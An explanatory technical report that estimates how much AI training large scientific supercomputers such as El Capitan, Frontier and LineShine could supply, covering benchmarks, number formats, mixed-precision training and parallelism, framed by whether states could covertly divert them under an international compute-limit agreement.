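# Scientific Supercomputers as AI Training Machines and as a Covert Compute Reserve

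## What scientific supercomputers are and how their AI capacity is estimated

A scientific supercomputer is a very large computer that runs simulations of physical systems, such as the climate, a new alloy or a nuclear weapon. Most serve many research groups at once. Each consists of thousands of nodes, which are servers with their own processors, memory and network links. Most of the largest machines pair ordinary processors with accelerators, usually GPUs, that do most of the arithmetic. A fast network lets the nodes exchange partial results while they work on the same problem. Companies train AI models on clusters built in much the same way, and most national supercomputers can train AI models too. Their training capacity is harder to estimate, because their owners usually publish their speed at a different task.

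LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, illustrates the difficulty. In November 2026 it held first place on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers whose owners choose to submit them, at 2.198 exaFLOPS (TOP500, 2026). (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and an exaFLOPS is 10^18 of them per second.) It has no GPUs. According to *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on brain simulation, it has 22,680 nodes with two 304-core processors in each. LineShine came only fourth in June on a second benchmark, which uses low-precision arithmetic much closer to that of AI training but does not measure training speed. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives it 7.92 exaFLOPS on that benchmark, about half the 16.7 of El Capitan, the American machine that it had just pushed into second place on the main list.

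### What the ranking measures

The TOP500 ranks machines by their speed on High-Performance Linpack (HPL), a benchmark that solves one large system of linear equations, Ax = b, in 64-bit arithmetic. With n unknowns, the standard method takes about (2/3)n³ operations, and the score is that count divided by the elapsed time. A system with ten million unknowns takes roughly 6.7 × 10^20 operations, or about five minutes on LineShine at its listed speed.

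Almost all of this work is multiplication of large, dense matrices, which is about the easiest work for a modern processor to do quickly. Even so, machines fall short of their peak speed, which they would reach if every arithmetic unit worked on every clock cycle. In the June list from TOP500 (2026), LineShine reached 80% of its peak on HPL, and Aurora, an Intel machine in Illinois, reached 51%. Simulations that spend their time waiting for memory reach a much smaller share of a machine's peak. LineShine also leads the ranking by HPCG, a benchmark that imitates such simulations, with 0.022 exaFLOPS, one percent of its HPL score.

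LineShine came fourth on the HPL-MxP benchmark. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025) describes it as the same kind of equation solving as HPL, but with the most computationally intensive part, which takes (2/3)n³ operations, done in low precision and then corrected to 64-bit accuracy. The score still uses HPL's operation count, so it is the 64-bit speed a machine would have needed to finish in the same time. On a big machine the correction takes almost no time, so the web page *HPL-MxP* calls the benchmark essentially a measurement of low-precision matrix speed. Scores were easy to inflate because halving the number of bits roughly doubles them, and the organisers set a 16-bit minimum after 8-bit submissions appeared around November 2025. El Capitan, which has AMD accelerators, scores 9.2 times higher on HPL-MxP than on HPL. LineShine scores only 3.6 times higher, which TOP500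 attributes to its lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators.

The list is also incomplete. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, built their own dataset of AI machines partly because companies have little reason to submit results, since an HPL run takes machine time away from paying work and gives competitors information. Chinese owners stopped submitting in 2022, presumably to avoid American sanctions, and LineShine is so far the one large exception. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports 18 Chinese systems and 163 American ones on the November list, a gap that probably reflects differences in submission at least as much as differences in ownership.

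A listed machine's HPL rank can be a very poor guide to its AI capacity. Pilz and colleagues compare Microsoft's Eagle, which uses Nvidia H100 chips, with Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs. Their HPL scores are close, at 0.56 and 0.44 exaFLOPS, but in 8-bit arithmetic Eagle's peak is 29 exaFLOPS and Fugaku's is 4.3.

### Number formats

A computer stores a decimal number much as scientific notation does, with a sign, an exponent that sets the size, and a string of digits called the mantissa. More exponent bits allow a wider range of sizes, and more mantissa bits reduce rounding error. The standard format for simulation is FP64, which has 64 bits. AI training mostly uses two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, and increasingly FP8, an 8-bit format with two variants.

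The table shows how each format stores the number 0.00000001, or 10⁻⁸. The bit counts and rounding steps come from *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (Kashi, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a survey from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The "step above 1" is the gap between 1 and the next larger number the format can hold. The last column shows the result of multiplying the number by 32,768 before storing it and dividing by 32,768 afterwards.

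| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Step above 1 | 10⁻⁸ as stored | 10⁻⁸ scaled up, stored, scaled back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 11 | 52 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | correct to 16 digits | no change |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.999999994 × 10⁻⁸ | no change |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | 1.0012 × 10⁻⁸ | no change |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0 | 0.9997 × 10⁻⁸ |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.93 × 10⁻⁸ |
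| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |

BF16 has the same exponent range as FP32, so it can hold the number, though only to two or three significant digits. FP16 has finer steps but a narrower range, and anything much below 6 × 10⁻⁸ becomes zero. If the number is first scaled up into FP16's range, FP16 is more accurate. INT8, an 8-bit format for whole numbers, is used mainly to run models after training.

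Scientists run simulations in FP64 partly from need and partly from habit. A simulation feeds each result into the next step, and a small error in a turbulent flow can grow until the answer is worthless. Kashi and colleagues cite tests of a widely used fluid-dynamics program in which 32-bit arithmetic was good enough for most smooth flows but not always for turbulent ones. The speedup in one test case was only 1.29 to 1.87 times. For decades, halving the bits could be expected to double the speed at most, so few fields had a reason to revisit their standards. Michael Matheson, a researcher at Oak Ridge, told the laboratory's news service that researchers "take the hammer out and go down the path they know".

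AI training tolerates more rounding error. Each training step adjusts the model's weights using an estimate from a small sample of the data. That estimate is already noisy, so a little rounding error usually does no harm. Mixed-precision training protects the few parts of the calculation where it does.

### Mixed-precision training

The recipe goes back to Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*. One training step in FP16 goes as follows:

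1. Keep a master copy of all the weights in FP32, and round it to make a 16-bit working copy.
2. Run the training data through the working copy and compute the loss, a number for how wrong the model's output is. The multiplications use 16 bits, and the running sums use 32.
3. Multiply the loss by a large factor, then work backwards through the model to get the gradients, which give the direction and size of the change that each weight needs. The factor carries through to every gradient and keeps the small ones from becoming zero.
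4. Divide the gradients by the same factor, and skip the step if any of them has overflowed.
5. Apply the update to the FP32 master copy.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that BF16's wider range makes the scaling factor unnecessary, but the FP32 master copy still matters. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078, so adding an update of 0.001 to a weight of 1 gives a result that rounds back to 1, and a thousand such updates would leave the weight unchanged. The FP32 copy accumulates the updates. After four, it reaches 1.004, which rounds up to 1.0078 in the BF16 working copy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that short fine-tuning runs with large updates often work without the FP32 copy, but that leaving it out hurts long runs.

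Narang and colleagues tested both safeguards by removing them. A Mandarin speech model that updated its weights directly in FP16 had a relative accuracy loss of 80%. An object detector failed to train without loss scaling, and a scaling factor of only 8 fixed this. With both safeguards, the image classifier ResNet-50 reached 76.04% accuracy, compared with 75.92% in full FP32. These models are tiny by current standards, but the method has also worked for much larger ones.

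The number of bits used in training has kept falling. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that a 12-billion-parameter model trained in a 4-bit Nvidia format was comparable in accuracy to an FP8 version. There seem to be limits, though. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model diverged partway through training when every layer used 4 bits. When the last 15% of the layers used BF16, the model finished with a training loss less than 1.2% worse than an all-BF16 run. The 4-bit method needs recent Nvidia chips with special hardware, which most supercomputers lack. BF16 remains the most useful common measure, with FP8 as an additional one for machines that support it.

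Chip designers have followed the AI market. *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024) lists Nvidia's H200 at 67 trillion FLOPS in FP64 and 989 trillion in FP16, and its successor, the B200, at 40 trillion and 2,250 trillion. The newer chip is therefore slower at the FP64 arithmetic used for the TOP500 but more than twice as fast at the FP16 arithmetic used for AI. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) argues that simulations will have to emulate FP64 on low-precision units. Either way, a machine's FP64 speed becomes a worse guide to its training speed with each generation of chips.

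### Why a state might want one for AI

Governments may one day agree to limit AI training, for instance by capping the number of operations in a single run. The obvious way to check compliance is to track AI chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) discusses customs records, location tracking and inspections, and notes that customs records can miss older chips and chips that a country makes itself. National supercomputers often contain one or the other, and they already have a building, a power supply and a legitimate purpose.

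A state that had signed such an agreement could keep its known AI data centres within the limit and secretly train AI on a machine that the other parties think of as a climate or physics computer. This hidden training is a *covert program*, and moving a declared machine from its stated use into one is *diversion*. How much the other parties should worry depends largely on how much training the machine could do. If a year of diversion would produce only a model several generations out of date, inspecting physics laboratories would be a poor use of inspectors' time, but if it would produce one near or beyond the agreed limit, supercomputers should be counted.

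### The estimate

The amount of training that a machine could supply is a product of five factors:

**usable operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip in the chosen format × share of peak × share of the machine obtained × seconds**

The first two are usually public, or a specialist can work them out. *Share of peak* is sustained training speed divided by peak speed in the same format. It covers losses to memory, network and software, and is normally well below the share the same machine reaches on HPL. The *share of the machine obtained* is included because a supercomputer has other users, and anyone who wants it for AI must compete with them or push them out.

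A hypothetical machine with 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 400 trillion BF16 operations per second, has a total peak of 4 × 10^18 operations per second, or 4 exaFLOPS. If training reaches 25% of peak and the program gets half of the machine, the usable rate is 5 × 10^17 operations per second. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, that comes to about 3.9 × 10^24 operations. Wasil and colleagues put the largest AI training runs as of 2024 at around 10^25 operations, which would take nearly eight months at this rate.

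Multiplying the peak by ninety days without applying the two shares would have given 3.1 × 10^25, which is eight times too high. The two shares are also the factors outsiders know least about. If the share of peak could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, and the share of the machine anywhere from 10% to 80%, the estimate for the same hardware ranges from 3 × 10^23 to 10^25. A more exact chip count would therefore do little to help an inspector narrow the estimate.

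The peak and the share of peak have to refer to the same number format. Suppose the invented chips can also run FP8 at twice their BF16 speed, but training in FP8 is only 1.5 times as fast in practice. The share of peak drops from 25% to about 19%, and anyone who pairs the FP8 peak with the BF16 share will overstate the machine's training speed by a third.

Machines with different chips are usually compared in *H100-equivalents*, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 performs about 990 trillion BF16 operations per second, so the invented machine equals about 4,000 H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's instead. The two methods agree for chips that, like the H100, run 8-bit arithmetic at twice their 16-bit speed, but disagree for the many supercomputer chips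 without fast 8-bit units. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* used the 8-bit measure and put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, nearly four thousand times the invented machine.

An H100-equivalent is a unit of peak speed, so it doesn't account for losses from the last three factors. Pilz and colleagues cite analysts who found that AMD's MI300X was less useful than the H100 for large training runs, despite its higher peak speed, because of its software. They also warn that a weak network can limit a machine's performance, though replacing one typically costs only 10 to 20% of the whole system's price, which a determined government could afford.

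## Peak speed in BF16 and FP8, machine by machine

A machine's peak BF16 speed is its number of chips times the peak speed of one chip. Both numbers are public for Frontier, which is at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and ranks third on the TOP500. Frontier has 9,408 nodes with four AMD MI250X accelerators each, according to *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* (Yin, Bose et al., 2024). Each MI250X contains two pieces of silicon, called dies, which software treats as separate GPUs, so Frontier has 75,264 of them. Each accelerator peaks at 383 trillion BF16 operations per second (383 TFLOPS), or 191.5 TFLOPS per die.

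75,264 dies × 191.5 TFLOPS = 14.4 exaFLOPS

That is seven times Frontier's FP64 peak of 2.06 exaFLOPS, and equals about 14,600 H100-equivalents.

The table repeats the calculation for nine machines, ordered by 16-bit peak. "Chips" means whole packages, so Frontier's entry is half its number of dies. System peaks are in exaFLOPS.

| Machine | Chip | Chips | 16-bit peak per chip (TFLOPS) | FP64 peak | 16-bit peak | 16-bit ÷ FP64 | FP8 peak |
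|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan (US) | AMD MI300A | 45,000 | 981 | 2.82 | 44.1 | 16 | 88 |
| Aurora (US) | Intel Max 1550 ("Ponte Vecchio") | 63,744 | 458 | 1.98 | 29.2 | 15 | no FP8 |
| JUPITER (Germany) | Nvidia GH200 | 23,536 | 989 | 1.23 | 23.3 | 19 | 47 |
| CNIS (China) | unnamed accelerator | 45,056 | 470 | 1.47 | 21.2 | 14 | none published |
| Frontier (US) | AMD MI250X | 37,632 | 383 | 2.06 | 14.4 | 7 | no FP8 |
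| LineShine (China) | LX2 | 45,360 | 241 | 2.74 | 10.9 | 4 | no FP8 |
| Alps (Switzerland) | Nvidia GH200 | 10,400 | 989 | 0.57 | 10.3 | 18 | 21 |
| New Sunway (China) | SW26010-Pro | 102,400 | 55 | 1.42 | 5.7 | 4 | none published |
| Fugaku (Japan) | Fujitsu A64FX | 158,976 | 13.5 | 0.54 | 2.1 | 4 | no FP8 |

The FP64 peaks of the listed machines come from TOP500, which publishes the number of cores in each machine instead of the number of chips. Dividing by the number of cores per chip usually gives the chip count. El Capitan has 11,340,000 cores, and TOP500 counts both the 24 ordinary cores and the 228 GPU compute units of each MI300A, so the machine has 45,000 MI300As. The same method gives exactly 10,624 nodes for Aurora, which matches the count in *AERIS* (2025), a paper on a weather model trained there.

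CNIS (China's New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer) and the newer Sunway machine are not on the TOP500, so their rows use figures from papers by their users. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 5,632 CNIS nodes with eight accelerators each, and gives each accelerator's peak as 32.7 TFLOPS in FP64 and 470 in FP16. The Sunway and Fugaku figures are from *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (Guo, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which reports a rocket-engine simulation run on both. For LineShine, *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives 241.2 TFLOPS per LX2 processor in FP16.

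### How firm the peaks are

The estimate of El Capitan's 16-bit peak comes from the MI300X, a sister of its MI300A chip that has no CPU cores. AMD rates the MI300X at 1,307 TFLOPS in BF16, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). The MI300A has three quarters as many GPU compute units at the same clock speed, which gives 981 TFLOPS per chip. AMD also quotes a "sparse" speed of 2,615 TFLOPS for the MI300X, but chips reach sparse speeds only when many of the numbers are zeros that the hardware can skip. That is rarely the case in ordinary training, so using the sparse figure would overstate El Capitan's peak by a factor of two.

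Aurora's entry is the least certain. *AERIS* gives 458 TFLOPS per GPU, but the chip would reach roughly 840 at Intel's full advertised clock speed. The lower number is probably what the GPUs can sustain within Aurora's power limits. TOP500's FP64 peak for Aurora also seems to assume a reduced clock, since it works out to about 31 TFLOPS per GPU, compared with the 52 that Intel advertises. Using 840 TFLOPS would put Aurora at 54 exaFLOPS, ahead of El Capitan.

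The other discrepancies are small. Yin and colleagues give Frontier 9,408 nodes, dividing TOP500's core count by the cores per node gives 9,604, and *Accelerating phase-field simulations on exascale computing systems for faster-than-real-time precipitate aging predictions* (2026) reports 9,856. The last count would raise Frontier's BF16 peak to 15.1 exaFLOPS. Fugaku's figures differ because of clock speed again. *The First Star-by-star N-body/Hydrodynamics Simulation of Our Galaxy* (2025) gives each processor an FP64 peak of 3.07 TFLOPS at 2.0 GHz, while the usual figure for the whole machine assumes 2.2 GHz and is therefore 10% higher.

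### Why some chips gain more from 16-bit arithmetic

On LineShine, Fugaku and the new Sunway, 16-bit arithmetic is four times as fast as FP64. One would expect this from hardware that processes a fixed width of data per clock cycle, because four 16-bit numbers fit in the space of one 64-bit number. An LX2 core does 128 FP64 operations per cycle, so 304 cores at 1.55 GHz reach 60.3 TFLOPS, and each halving of the bits doubles that. Sunway is unusual because the peaks implied by Guo and colleagues' results are the same in FP64 and FP32, but four times as high in FP16.

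A chip designed mostly for AI can do much better than a factor of four. The area of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the mantissa length. FP64 has 53 significant bits (52 stored and an implicit leading 1) and BF16 has 8, so a BF16 multiplier needs roughly a fortieth of the area.

Small multipliers are useful only if the chip can keep them supplied with instructions and data. According to *Beyond double precision* (Bayraktar, 2025), a talk by an Nvidia engineering director, fetching and decoding one instruction and its operands takes about 30 picojoules, twenty times the 1.5 picojoules used by a single FP16 multiply-and-add. Nvidia's tensor cores reduce this overhead to 22% by multiplying whole small matrices under one instruction. AMD's and Intel's accelerators have similar matrix units. The LX2 has them too, but they also run FP64, and the speeds of the formats stay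 in proportion.

The ratios for JUPITER and Alps in the table are a little too high, probably because TOP500 uses a conservative clock speed for FP64. Nvidia's published speeds for the H200, a chip of the same generation, give a ratio of about 15.

Because these ratios differ, the machines rank differently by 16-bit peak than by HPL score. LineShine, first on HPL, comes sixth in the table. Alps has a fifth of LineShine's HPL score and almost the same 16-bit peak. CNIS has about half of LineShine's FP64 peak and nearly twice its FP16 peak, so it was probably the stronger of the two Chinese machines for training, although LineShine attracted the headlines in June. HPC7, which belongs to the Italian oil company Eni, has a quarter of LineShine's HPL score but a higher 16-bit peak. It uses the same MI300A chips as El Capitan, and its core count implies about 13,700 of them, or 13.5 exaFLOPS in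 BF16. The Express Tribune (2026) carried a Reuters report in which technology and policy experts said that first place did not give China the world's fastest computer for AI.

LineShine also drew more power than JUPITER for its listed HPL result, 42.2 megawatts compared with 15.8, even though JUPITER's 16-bit peak is about twice as high.

### HPL-MxP step by step

Peak speeds are multiplications on paper. The HPL-MxP benchmark is the nearest thing to a public measurement of what large machines do in low precision, and its rules explain what the scores mean. A run goes as follows, according to HPL-AI's *Rules* (HPL-AI was the benchmark's earlier name) and Dongarra and Luszczek:

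1. Generate a large matrix A in which each diagonal entry equals the sum of the sizes of all the other entries in its row. Programs can solve such a system safely without pivoting, which means reordering the rows to avoid dividing by very small numbers.
2. Rescale the matrix if necessary, so that its entries fit the narrow range of a 16-bit format. The clock is already running.
3. Factor A into two triangular matrices, L and U. A typical program handles narrow strips of the matrix in FP32 and then updates everything that remains by multiplying matrices in FP16, with the sums kept in FP32.
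4. Use L and U to get a first, rough solution x.
5. Calculate in FP64 how far Ax misses b, and use L and U again to turn the miss into a correction to x. Repeat until x is accurate enough. A run that needs more than 50 rounds is invalid.
6. Check the error against the same threshold as HPL, and divide (2/3)n³ + (3/2)n² operations by the total time.

A single equation shows how step 5 improves a rough answer. Suppose 7x = 1, and a crude calculator gives 1/7 as 0.14. The first solution is x = 0.14, and 7 × 0.14 = 0.98, which misses 1 by 0.02. Multiplying that miss by 0.14 gives a correction of 0.0028, so x becomes 0.1428. The new miss is 0.0004, and the next correction brings x to 0.142856, close to the true value of 0.142857. Each round made the error fifty times smaller, even though the calculator still gave 1/7 as 0.14, because the misses were computed exactly.

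The corrections take little of a large run's time because they need far fewer operations than the factoring. LineShine's HPL run had about 37.6 million unknowns (n). Factoring a matrix of that size takes 3.6 × 10^22 operations, while one round of correction takes around 4n², or 5.7 × 10^15, six million times fewer. Correction rounds do fewer operations per second because they use FP64 and spend much of their time waiting for memory, but they would have to be extremely slow to add much to the run time.

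The June 2026 scores from TOP500 are below, in exaFLOPS, with the 16-bit peaks from the first table.

| Machine | HPL | HPL-MxP | HPL-MxP ÷ HPL | 16-bit peak | HPL-MxP as a percentage of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 1.81 | 16.7 | 9.2 | 44.1 | 38% |
| Aurora | 1.01 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 29.2 | 40% |
| Frontier | 1.35 | 11.4 | 8.4 | 14.4 | 79% |
| LineShine | 2.20 | 7.92 | 3.6 | 10.9 | 72% |

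The order matches that of the 16-bit peaks, which is some evidence that the peaks are right. HPL-MxP also ranks some AI clusters higher than HPL does. CHIE-4, which belongs to the Japanese company SoftBank, came fifth in November 2025 with 3.3 exaFLOPS, according to TOP500's *El Capitan retains 1 as JUPITER becomes Europe's first exascale system* (2025). That is 24.4 times its HPL score, which must therefore be about 0.14 exaFLOPS.

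Using these scores as training speeds in the estimate would still be a mistake. The benchmark spends almost all of its time multiplying very large matrices, and whoever runs it can choose n so that the matrices fill the machine's memory. A language model's matrices are much smaller, and between multiplications the chips do other work, such as normalising values and moving data, that the matrix units cannot speed up. The chips must also exchange gradients over the network at every training step. The benchmark is also short. At its HPL-MxP speed, LineShine would need about 75 minutes for a matrix of the size above, whereas a large training run lasts weeks or months and loses time to failed nodes.

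Frontier scores about 151 TFLOPS per die on HPL-MxP, while the fastest small language model in Yin and colleagues' tests trained at 76 TFLOPS per die, about 40% of the die's peak.

The comparison is less clear for El Capitan and Aurora because their scores are so low relative to peak. Their owners may not have fully tuned the benchmark, or may have run it on only part of the machine. In either case, a good training program might fall less far below HPL-MxP than it does on Frontier. We can't tell from the scores alone whether either explanation is right.

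### Which machines have FP8

Only three machines in the table have an FP8 peak: El Capitan, JUPITER and Alps. Nvidia introduced FP8 with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the GPU in the GH200. According to Bayraktar, FP8 on Hopper has twice the throughput of the 16-bit formats. AMD's MI300 series also runs FP8 at twice its BF16 speed, but the older MI250X in Frontier lacks FP8. Aurora's Intel GPUs, the LX2 and the A64FX support INT8 but not FP8. Zhou and colleagues list no format smaller than FP16 for the accelerators in CNIS, and Guo and colleagues list none for the Sunway processor.

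Dongarra gives LineShine about 40 × 10^18 INT8 operations per second, nearly four times its FP16 peak, but INT8 is a poor format for training because its values are evenly spaced. Suppose the largest number in a block of gradients is 1 and the block also contains 0.003. With 127 steps between 0 and 1, each step is about 0.008, so 0.003 rounds to zero. FP8 has finer steps near zero. If the program first multiplies the block by 256, the E4M3 variant stores 0.003 as 0.0029 once the scaling is undone.

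A chip without FP8 can train the same models in BF16, but training is slower and takes more memory. In FP8 the weights and intermediate results take half the space and half the time to move, and the matrix units do twice as many operations per second. The speedup in a real run is less than twofold because some of the work stays in higher precision, but it can still change which machine is faster. Frontier, which lacks FP8, has a higher BF16 peak than Alps, 14.4 exaFLOPS to 10.3. If FP8 made training on Alps 1.5 times as fast, and both machines otherwise reached the same share of their BF16 peak, Alps would be slightly faster.

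The share of this gain that a program could count on depends on how well FP8 training works. By mid-2025 it was established practice for some very large models. Bayraktar names Llama 4, a family of models from Meta, as the latest example, and Nvidia's work on 4-bit training, published later that year, used an FP8 model as the standard to match. The difficulty is choosing the scaling factors. Hopper chips apply a single factor to an entire matrix, and the program has to either calculate it at every step or reuse one from earlier steps. Reusing a factor makes training about 10% faster but slightly less accurate. The Chinese company DeepSeek wrote its own recipe with finer scaling, though Bayraktar concedes that such recipes reduce speed on Hopper. The next generation, Blackwell, has hardware that applies a separate factor to every 32 numbers.

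JUPITER and Alps have Hopper chips, which support FP8 in its more awkward form, but companies have already used that form at scale. All of these examples ran on Nvidia hardware, whereas El Capitan uses AMD chips, so its 88 exaFLOPS in FP8 are best treated as a hardware limit. Its BF16 peak of 44.1 exaFLOPS is the safer figure for an estimate.

### Training without BF16

A missing format can also affect the quality of the model. Summit, Frontier's predecessor at Oak Ridge, had 4,608 nodes with six Nvidia V100 GPUs each. The V100 can multiply in FP16 but not in BF16. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the RedPajama-INCITE language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, were trained on Summit using a reconstruction of the dataset behind Meta's LLaMA.

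Because FP16 has a narrow range, they had to use loss scaling to keep training stable. They also had to lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. They used 0.00016 for the smaller model and 0.00012 for the 7-billion-parameter model, below what Meta had reported for LLaMA, and thought this might have affected how well the models learned. They could use only 3,072 of Summit's 27,648 GPUs for the larger model and 1,536 for the smaller, because the network was slow and they shared the machine with other users.

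Both models finished training, the smaller on 800 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read) and the larger on about a trillion. On HELM, a collection of language tests, the 3-billion-parameter model beat open models of similar size by 3 to 5 points. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.1 points below LLaMA-7B and 1.0 below Falcon-7B, another open model. It lagged only on tests that compare the probabilities a model assigns to right and wrong answers, and did about as well as the others on tests where it had to write the answer.

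Weber and colleagues suspect that FP16 contributed to the gap through the lower learning rate. They have no matching BF16 run to confirm this, and their dataset also differed from Meta's in ways they could not identify, because Meta had described its data only briefly. The evidence for a quality penalty is therefore suggestive at best, and any penalty was modest.

The run was also small. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training the larger model took about 4 × 10^22 operations, roughly a thousandth of the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta reported for its Llama 3.1 405B model in 2024. Instability in FP16 could well be a bigger problem at Llama's scale, where a failure can waste weeks of computing. Frontier, Aurora and LineShine all support BF16, and Yin and colleagues chose it on Frontier for its numerical stability. Fugaku does not support BF16, and the published peak for the new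 Sunway is also for FP16. A state training a large language model on either of these machines, which are already near the bottom of the table, would probably have to work around the same limits as the RedPajama team.

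## How much of its peak Frontier reaches in training

Frontier's BF16 peak is 14.4 exaFLOPS, and researchers have published training speeds for jobs that used from one node to almost half the machine. Most of these figures come from short speed tests, and range from 57% of peak on a single node to about 18% on tens of thousands of dies. Two projects that trained language models to completion seem to have averaged a little over 20%, counting every hour they spent on the machine.

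Papers about Frontier usually call each die a GPU, so "1,024 MI250X GPUs" tends to mean 512 MI250X chips. All counts below are of dies, each with a peak of 191.5 TFLOPS.

### Losses inside each chip

A Frontier die falls short of its peak even when it only multiplies matrices. In *Democratizing AI*, Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025) had a single die multiply square BF16 matrices of many sizes. The best result was 125 TFLOPS, or 65% of peak, whereas an Nvidia A100 reached 90% of its peak in the same test. Frontier's dies ran faster than this on HPL-MxP, so 65% is probably not a hard limit, and better BF16 software might raise the figure.

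Real models also contain matrices of awkward shapes. In a model with 320 billion parameters, Singh and colleagues found that one kind of multiplication ran at 6% of peak while the others reached 55%, only because the software had laid the matrices out differently. Their program now times each multiplication in three layouts during the first batch of training data and keeps the fastest, which cut computation time from 30.1 seconds to 13.2. The 76 TFLOPS per die was Yin and colleagues' best result for models of about a billion parameters. Models of that size with a different number and width of layers reached as little as 58. A faster routine for attention, the step in which a language model relates the tokens of a text to each other, raised the best result to 84 TFLOPS, or 44% of peak.

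The arithmetic units also have to wait for memory. A die can read about 1.6 terabytes per second, so it must do about 120 operations per byte to reach its 16-bit peak. In *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023) measured more than 180 operations per byte for models with 22 billion and 175 billion parameters, and concluded that memory speed was not the limit. They put the break-even point near one operation per byte, which looks far too low for 16-bit arithmetic, but their measurement also exceeds 120. That measurement is an average, though, and steps such as normalisation do far fewer operations per byte. Yin and colleagues found that matrix multiplication took 66% of a layer's running time in a medium-sized model and 91% in a large one, so large models lose less time waiting for memory.

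Memory capacity matters because a training program stores much more than the weights. AdamW, the usual method for turning gradients into weight updates, keeps two running averages for every weight. The table shows the total memory needed for a model with 70 billion parameters.

| Stored item | Format | Bytes per parameter | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the weights | BF16 | 2 | 140 GB |
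| Gradients | BF16 | 2 | 140 GB |
| Master copy of the weights | FP32 | 4 | 280 GB |
| Average of recent gradients | FP32 | 4 | 280 GB |
| Average of recent squared gradients | FP32 | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total | | 16 | 1,120 GB |

A die has 64 GB of memory, so this model needs at least 18 dies, and more in practice because the intermediate results of each step also take up memory. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (Xu, Shafi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. Dash and colleagues count 14 bytes, with gradients in FP32 but only one running average. Frontier has 4.8 million GB of accelerator memory in total, enough for models far larger than anyone has trained. But a model that doesn't fit on one die has to be split, and the pieces have to exchange data constantly.

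### Splitting a model across dies

The speed of these exchanges depends on where the dies are. The two dies of one MI250X can exchange 200 GB per second, while dies on different chips in the same node can exchange 50 to 100. A whole node has 100 GB per second to the rest of the machine, or 12.5 per die if all eight send at once. Xu and colleagues compare this with the DGX A100, a common Nvidia server with eight GPUs, which has up to 600 GB per second between GPUs and 200 between servers. But the DGX does about 1.6 times as much arithmetic at peak, so relative to computing speed, Frontier's network is only about a fifth slower between nodes, though much slower within a node.

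**Data parallelism** gives every die, or group of dies, a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. At the end of each step the copies average their gradients so they all make the same update. Yin and colleagues measured message traffic of about twice the model's size per die per step. A simple version needs the full 16 bytes per parameter on every die, so most programs use ZeRO, a family of methods that split this data among the dies. ZeRO-1 splits the master weights and the running averages among N dies, which reduces the memory per die to 4 + 12/N bytes per parameter without adding traffic. With eight dies, the 7-billion-parameter model needs 38.5 GB on each and fits. ZeRO-3 splits everything and needs only 16/N bytes, but the dies must then collect each layer's weights from one another before using them, which raises the traffic by half, according to Xu and colleagues.

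**Tensor parallelism** splits each layer's matrices across several dies, and each die multiplies its own slice. The dies must combine their partial results before the next layer can start, so an 80-layer model must pause to communicate at least 80 times in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. Dash and colleagues found that training slowed as they cut a 1.4-billion-parameter model into more slices, even within a single node, and they advise against spreading the slices across nodes.

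**Pipeline parallelism** puts successive groups of layers, called stages, on different dies. Each stage passes only its final results to the next, so there is little traffic, but the later stages sit idle while the pipeline fills and the earlier ones while it empties. With p stages and m small batches, the idle time is about (p − 1)/m of the working time. For 64 stages and 1,600 small batches, that is 63/1,600, or about 4%. With only 64 small batches, the step would take almost twice as long as one with no idle time.

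Dash and colleagues combined all of these for a trillion-parameter model. They split each layer across the eight dies of one node and spread the 128 layers over 64 nodes, so one copy of the model took 512 dies. Additional copies ran in data parallel.

### Short speed tests

Their software was Megatron-DeepSpeed, a widely used training program written for Nvidia chips, which they had first adapted to run on AMD's software. The 22-billion-parameter model reached 38% of peak and the 175-billion-parameter model 36%. The trillion-parameter test, on 1,024 dies, reached 32%, or 61 TFLOPS per die. It lasted ten training steps, and nobody trained the model further. When they tripled both the number of dies and the batch size, the speed per die stayed the same.

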